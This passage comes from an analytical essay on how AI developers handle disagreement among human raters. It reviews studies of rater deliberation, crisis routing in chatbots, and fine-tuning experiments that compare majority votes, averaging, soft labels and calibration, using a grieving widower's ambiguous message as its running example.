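Groups were less likely to resolve a case if members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group gave taste as a reason, the odds of resolving the case were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. For vague definitions and contradictory evidence, they were less than a quarter of what they were if nobody gave that reason. This fits the idea that discussion resolves mistakes more readily than differences in values. However, members gave their reasons after the discussion,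 and people who have just failed to agree may be more inclined to call the question subjective. The task made no clear difference, as groups resolved disputes about sarcasm at least as readily as disputes about the sentences.

Schaekermann and colleagues also report that their method discouraged groupthink. When two people disagreed with a third, the group adopted the majority's original answer about half the time. But the other half includes every case that stayed unresolved, so the result doesn't rule out pressure from the majority. The researchers had also promised a bonus if everyone in a group chose the right answer, which may have encouraged people to converge.

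Chen and Zhang instead had groups discuss disagreements and propose a guideline that would prevent similar ones. New raters then used the guidelines, which reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the 10% of online comments with the most disagreement about toxicity but had no significant effect across all the comments. One guideline was that criticising policies rather than people isn't toxic, which helps only when a comment criticises a policy.

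The improvement is modest and rests on about five comments. Items picked for unusually high disagreement also tend to show less disagreement when new people rate them, whatever the instructions. But giving raters more context produced no significant drop in disagreement on the same comments, so this regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

None of these experiments involved replies to people in distress. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), however, two clinicians scored how severe the stigma in passages was, and discussed any scores that differed by more than a point, without a facilitator. They agreed on a score in most of these cases, and some discussions led the researchers to update the scoring guide. This suggests that experts can often settle a disagreement about a narrow question. In the few remaining cases, the researchers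 kept both scores but used the average, which neither clinician had endorsed.

In the widower's case, discussion would probably help most if the raters had imagined him differently or misunderstood the effect of asking about suicide. It would help least if they already agreed on those points, though the next decision-maker could still learn from their reasons what the dispute is about.

### Routing live conversations

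Training can't prepare a model for every conversation, so developers also intervene while people are talking to it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. Clinicians advised on when to create these notes and how long to use them.

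Such notes could help with the widower's ambiguous message. If he had asked about lethal doses the week before, a model would have much more reason to ask him about suicide. In tests where the risk emerged across several conversations, OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could lead a model to treat an ordinary mourner as suicidal.

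Passing a conversation to a human is rarer. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the company might refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, in order to protect users' privacy.

False alarms are one reason human review is difficult at this scale. Suppose 0.15% of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,350 people correctly and 10,000 incorrectly. Sending all of them a more careful reply might be reasonable, but contacting a relative or the police about all of them would not. Choosing the detector's threshold raises the same disagreement the raters had, since a lower threshold reaches more suicidal people but also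 disturbs more mourners.

### Objections and replies

Experts disagree too, and escalation can make their disagreement less visible. If a developer consults only one psychiatrist, who puts safety first, the ruling may look like settled medical opinion when another psychiatrist would have ruled differently. Developers can reduce this risk by having several experts answer independently before they discuss the case, and by checking, as Lyu and colleagues did, whether the dissenting answers would change the result. Expert disagreement should lower confidence in a ruling, but it doesn't make lay raters better informed.

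A written rule also lets whoever writes it settle the dispute. Whoever wrote "ask about safety" overrules the four raters who preferred B, and those raters may never learn who it was. This is a serious objection if the rule is secret. If the rule is published, mourners, clinicians and journalists can see what the company chose and object to it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a reward model. Publication also makes responsibility clearer, because the company can't blame its contractors. But it doesn't oblige the company to listen, so the company should also say who can request a change and how it will respond.

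Expert review takes time, and people keep sending messages while it goes on. One review of a general rule can cover many cases, and a developer can adopt a provisional rule until the experts finish. Mu and colleagues found rules quicker to correct than raters' data, because a better instruction for the grading model applies to every reply at once, while fixing human labels can mean collecting them again. For the same reason, a careless rule is more dangerous than a careless rater, since it affects every conversation it covers rather than a few comparisons.

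A ruling can also erase the disagreement that prompted it. Once the developer relabels the widower's pairs, the data may look as if everyone had always preferred C. Storing the original votes, the raters' reasons and any expert dissent with the ruling would prevent this and show when to reopen the question. Suppose a panel approved asking about suicide because it believed that 2% of such men were in danger. If later research put the figure at 0.5%, there would be 199 men who were only grieving for every man in danger, instead of 49. A developer who had kept the panel's reasons would know to consult the panel again.

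## Fine-tuning experiments that compare the methods

We can calculate which reply each method favours for the widower, but we have to train a model to see how it behaves on messages that nobody has rated.

A fair comparison would train several copies of one model on the same raters' judgments, varying only the method for handling disagreement. Each copy would need the same amount of data. Keeping only unanimous judgments shrinks the dataset, so a model trained on them may do badly just because it had fewer examples. A researcher can check this by training another copy on an equally small random sample of all the judgments.

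The test mustn't favour one method either. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and one model gives A a 60% chance of winning while another gives it 99%. If the test counts how often a model picks the majority's favourite, both models are scored as correct. If it measures the squared distance from the raters' vote share, the first has an error of 0 and the second 0.15. Counting majority picks hides any benefit of soft labels, while measuring distance from the vote share favours a model trained to predict that share. For a chatbot, a better test would be to have new people judge the replies it writes.

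### Five treatments of the same toxicity ratings

Ali and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for language models. They had 1,095 raters judge replies to prompts about gender, and used DPO to tune seven "uncensored" open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. DPO needs pairs of replies, but the raters had scored replies one at a time, so the researchers treated the higher-rated reply as preferred and the lower-rated one as rejected.

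Every model was tuned on five versions of the toxicity ratings, each prepared in a different way. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change in score from the untuned models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Labels left (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 | 1,761 |
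| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 | about 260 |

The paper doesn't report how many training pairs each treatment produced. The estimates assume one label per reply after aggregation and use the finding that raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

Full consensus did worst, but it also had by far the least data. A pair needs two labelled replies, so the loss of pairs was probably greater than the loss of labels. In the worked case, only reply C got the same score from all ten raters, which would leave one labelled reply and no pair. Without a model trained on a similarly small random sample, nobody can tell how much of the poor result comes from the filter itself.

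None of the treatments damaged the models' general knowledge much. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the seven models averaged 41% before tuning and between 40% and 41% after each treatment. Two of the seven did no better than guessing even before tuning.

### The 53% headline

The paper's abstract reports that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, which matches the reductions of 0.242 and 0.158. But averaging, which also discards the disagreement, reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting. That is 0.071 of the 0.084 advantage gained by keeping every rating, and Ali and colleagues describe averaging and keeping every rating as comparable. The result is better evidence against this form of majority voting than for preserving disagreement.

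Majority voting was at a disadvantage because each reply had only about three raters, who chose among five ratings. Two raters who disagree always tie. If each rating were equally likely, three raters would all choose different ones 48% of the time. Ties were broken at random, so the "majority" label was often just one person's rating. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater.

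Differences in strictness between raters may also have mattered. Each participant rated five replies drawn at random from the whole pool, so very few people would have seen two replies to the same prompt. Most training pairs probably compared ratings from two different people. If a strict person rated a mild reply and a lenient person rated an insulting one, the pair could wrongly rank the insulting reply as better. Averaging several ratings or pooling all of them reduces such errors.

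Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting did. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers matched the number of training steps, so these models may simply have trained for longer.

Disagreement itself probably did not cause the lower toxicity. Some of the dissenting raters found a reply harmless, and including their ratings should weaken the evidence that it is harmful. DPO also does not preserve a split between raters, because it pools conflicting pairs. The experiment therefore compared pooling, a mean, a majority vote, a single rater and a filter, but did not test a model that predicts the spread of judgments.

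Another limitation is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time on average, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. Nobody asked the original raters, or people like them, whether the tuned models' replies were better.

The disagreement experiment also measured only toxicity. All four replies to the widower would score close to 0, so this test couldn't distinguish a direct question about suicide from a bland condolence.

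### Whose ratings, and on what scale

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues tuned models on the ratings of one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each group they compared. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. This difference is less than half the gap between majority voting and keeping every rating.

GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as emotionally aware or not. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more emotionally aware replies per hundred than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was about the same size. Changing which group's toxicity ratings were used for training had no detectable effect on emotional awareness, and changing which group's emotional awareness ratings were used had no detectable effect on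 toxicity.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge, may rate emotional awareness more as liberal and white raters do, so these results don't show that those raters are better judges of it. A judge closer to the Black or conservative raters might have reversed the result. Conservative and Black raters had given the original replies higher scores on average, but DPO compares two replies, so raising all of a group's scores equally doesn't change which reply it prefers. Either the groups also ranked some replies differently, or the gap arose by chance.

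The researchers also converted the five-point toxicity ratings to shorter scales. Training on the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale (disagree, neutral, agree) and 0.198 for a two-point scale that left out the neutral ratings. The reduction with five points was 22% larger than with two.

Some of this advantage could come from having more pairs to train on, because a shorter scale loses whole comparisons as well as information about strength. One of the six raters who favour A scores the widower's replies A to D as 5, 3, 4 and 2, which gives a winner in all six pairs. On a three-point scale, A and C tie, so five pairs remain. On a two-point scale, B also drops out as neutral, leaving only the pairs in which A and C each beat D.

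The last experiment compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to a prompt relative to one another. The models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, toxicity ratings only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional-awareness ratings only | −0.146 | +0.083 |
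| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO worked much better on these data. In the first row, training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness almost as much as training on emotional awareness did. The two measures may largely reflect one change, from crude replies to milder ones, and a mild reply to a grieving man can still be a poor one.

### Classifiers of abuse and hate

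Researchers have run more controlled comparisons with classifiers, which sort text instead of writing it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five raters considered cyberbullying. The raters chose between mild, moderate and severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The researchers trained one model to predict the majority label and an otherwise identical model to predict the vote shares.

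The two models had almost equal macro-F1 scores against the majority label, 0.685 and 0.696. Their Brier scores for predicted vote shares, where lower is better, differed far more, at 0.294 for the majority-trained model and 0.155 for the other.

Much of that gap came from overconfidence, which a developer can correct without retraining. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's output scores by one number. The table shows how much of the gap between 0.294 and 0.069 each step closes. A score of 0.069 is roughly the best possible when five votes are only a sample of opinion.

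| Model | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority-trained | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, with the same correction | 0.137 | 70% |

Retraining therefore added little once the correction was in place. The correction also worked about as well when the researchers fitted it with one vote per comment, which is encouraging for preference datasets where most pairs have a single rater. On two other datasets, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap for irony and 27% for abuse, and fitting a correction to the vote shares added nothing.

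Correcting a reward model's overconfidence doesn't show a developer which items are contested. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance that a rater prefers A to B, and an 80% chance that a rater prefers B to D. If 60% of raters actually prefer A to B and all of them prefer B to D, the model is right on average but wrong about both pairs. A correction that divides both score gaps by the same number leaves them equal, so the model still can't distinguish the contested pair from the unanimous one. Bisharat and colleagues found that their models' confidence did not track human disagreement.

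Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, report a null result on a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained one model on majority labels, one on vote shares and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters.

| | Majority labels | Vote shares | One output per rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
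| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The last row covers posts that some raters called "hateful" and others "offensive", but none called "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training can't solve the problem, and that developers should change how they collect judgments, for example by asking raters for a degree of harm.

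That conclusion is too strong, because the test counts the majority label as the truth. If two raters call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, a model that labels it offensive is marked wrong. The model with separate outputs also averages them before answering, which discards the differences it was built to learn. Its lower confidence when wrong is still useful, because a developer could send uncertain cases to a person.

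*What Majority Labels Hide* compared the same three approaches on 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, which three native speakers of the relevant dialect had judged for sexism. Macro-F1 was again about the same across the approaches, and neither vote shares nor separate outputs reliably identified contested comments. Vote shares helped models match the raters on contested comments but made them match less well on unanimous ones. That could be a problem for messages about suicide, where a developer wants the model to be confident if every rater sees an emergency. But Bisharat and colleagues' vote-share model beat its counterpart on unanimous comments too, so this drawback isn't inevitable.

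Some studies report larger benefits. In Muscato and colleagues' experiments, soft labels gave higher macro-F1 than majority labels in seven of eight comparisons, by more than 20 points on hate speech. But the majority-trained models for hate speech, like the study's ensemble, had learned almost nothing, so they were easy to beat. In the eighth comparison, on abusive language, majority labels scored 12 points higher.

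In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found that soft labels brought predictions 32% closer to the raters' distribution on average, with no loss of accuracy. The models' uncertainty also followed the raters' much more closely. The three datasets covered sentence meaning, politeness and photographs. Two of them have dozens of votes per item, and a split among raters is far easier to learn from dozens of votes than from three.

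Emotion labelling gave a more typical result. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels lowered the error in predicted vote shares from 0.681 to 0.548, but macro-F1 also fell, from 0.616 to 0.607. The comparison was with labels that counted an emotion as present if any rater chose it, not with a majority vote.

### Chat models and reward models

For chat models, most comparisons use ordinary requests. During training, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 raters and gives less weight to those with low estimates. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% with standard DPO to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

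These gains are larger than those Huang and colleagues got from Dawid–Skene labels on the same dataset. However, the two studies' ordinary DPO models differed by about a point, so some of the difference in gains may come from the set-up. A general benchmark also can't show whether the discounted raters were careless or held minority views.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that a small set of reward models matched the raters' vote shares better than any single model that always picks one response could. When raters split 6–4, a single model of this kind has a squared error of at least 0.16, while five models that split 3–2 in the same direction have none. But a single Bradley–Terry model that gives the majority's choice a 60% chance would also have no error, so the comparison uses a weak baseline.

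Keeping all the data can also make results worse. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains agents on control tasks from people's live feedback. Pooling everyone's feedback into one reward model worked poorly because people had given conflicting labels to similar behaviour. The method instead uses soft labels that reflect how much separate reward models agree. Control tasks are very different from prompts about bereavement, but the result is a reason not to treat Ali and colleagues' experiment as a general case for pooling.

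### What each method does with the widower's message

The table shows which reply each method favours if training works as intended. Reply A asks directly about suicide and gives a crisis line, B does neither, C asks gently, and D is the bland condolence.

| Method | Favoured reply |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | A |
| Mean score | C |
| Pooled votes or soft labels | C if the comparisons include D, otherwise A |
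| One randomly chosen rater | A with a 60% chance, B with a 40% chance |
| Matching the raters' first choices | A for 60% of senders, B for 40% |
| Penalising spread, or protecting the worst-off group | C, or B if C isn't available |
| Personalisation | A or B, depending on his earlier choices |
| Keeping only unanimous comparisons | Not D, but no guidance on A |
| Dawid–Skene reliability weights | A, with the four dissenting votes treated as errors |
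| Weighting votes by strength of preference | C |
| A rule to ask about safety first and give a crisis line once he confirms the risk | C |
| A rule to give a crisis line immediately | A |

No experiment seems to have checked these outcomes by training chat models with the different methods and testing them on people in distress. Ali and colleagues measured emotional awareness when they varied the group and the training algorithm, but not when they varied how they handled disagreement. Their measure also doesn't cover warmth, since a reply can identify grief correctly and still sound cold.

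There is also no such comparison for crisis referral. On refusals, Mu and colleagues compared written rules with raters' safety judgments, but did not compare different ways of combining those judgments. Hedging, such as telling the widower that his message could mean two things, is also untested. The closest work is *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexism that selects training pairs partly by rater agreement and lets the model abstain from a verdict. But abstaining from a label is much simpler than talking to someone whose meaning is unclear.

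The missing test wouldn't have to be very large. If 50% of replies from a model trained with one method included a question about safety, compared with 60% from a model trained with another, about 390 replies from each model would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
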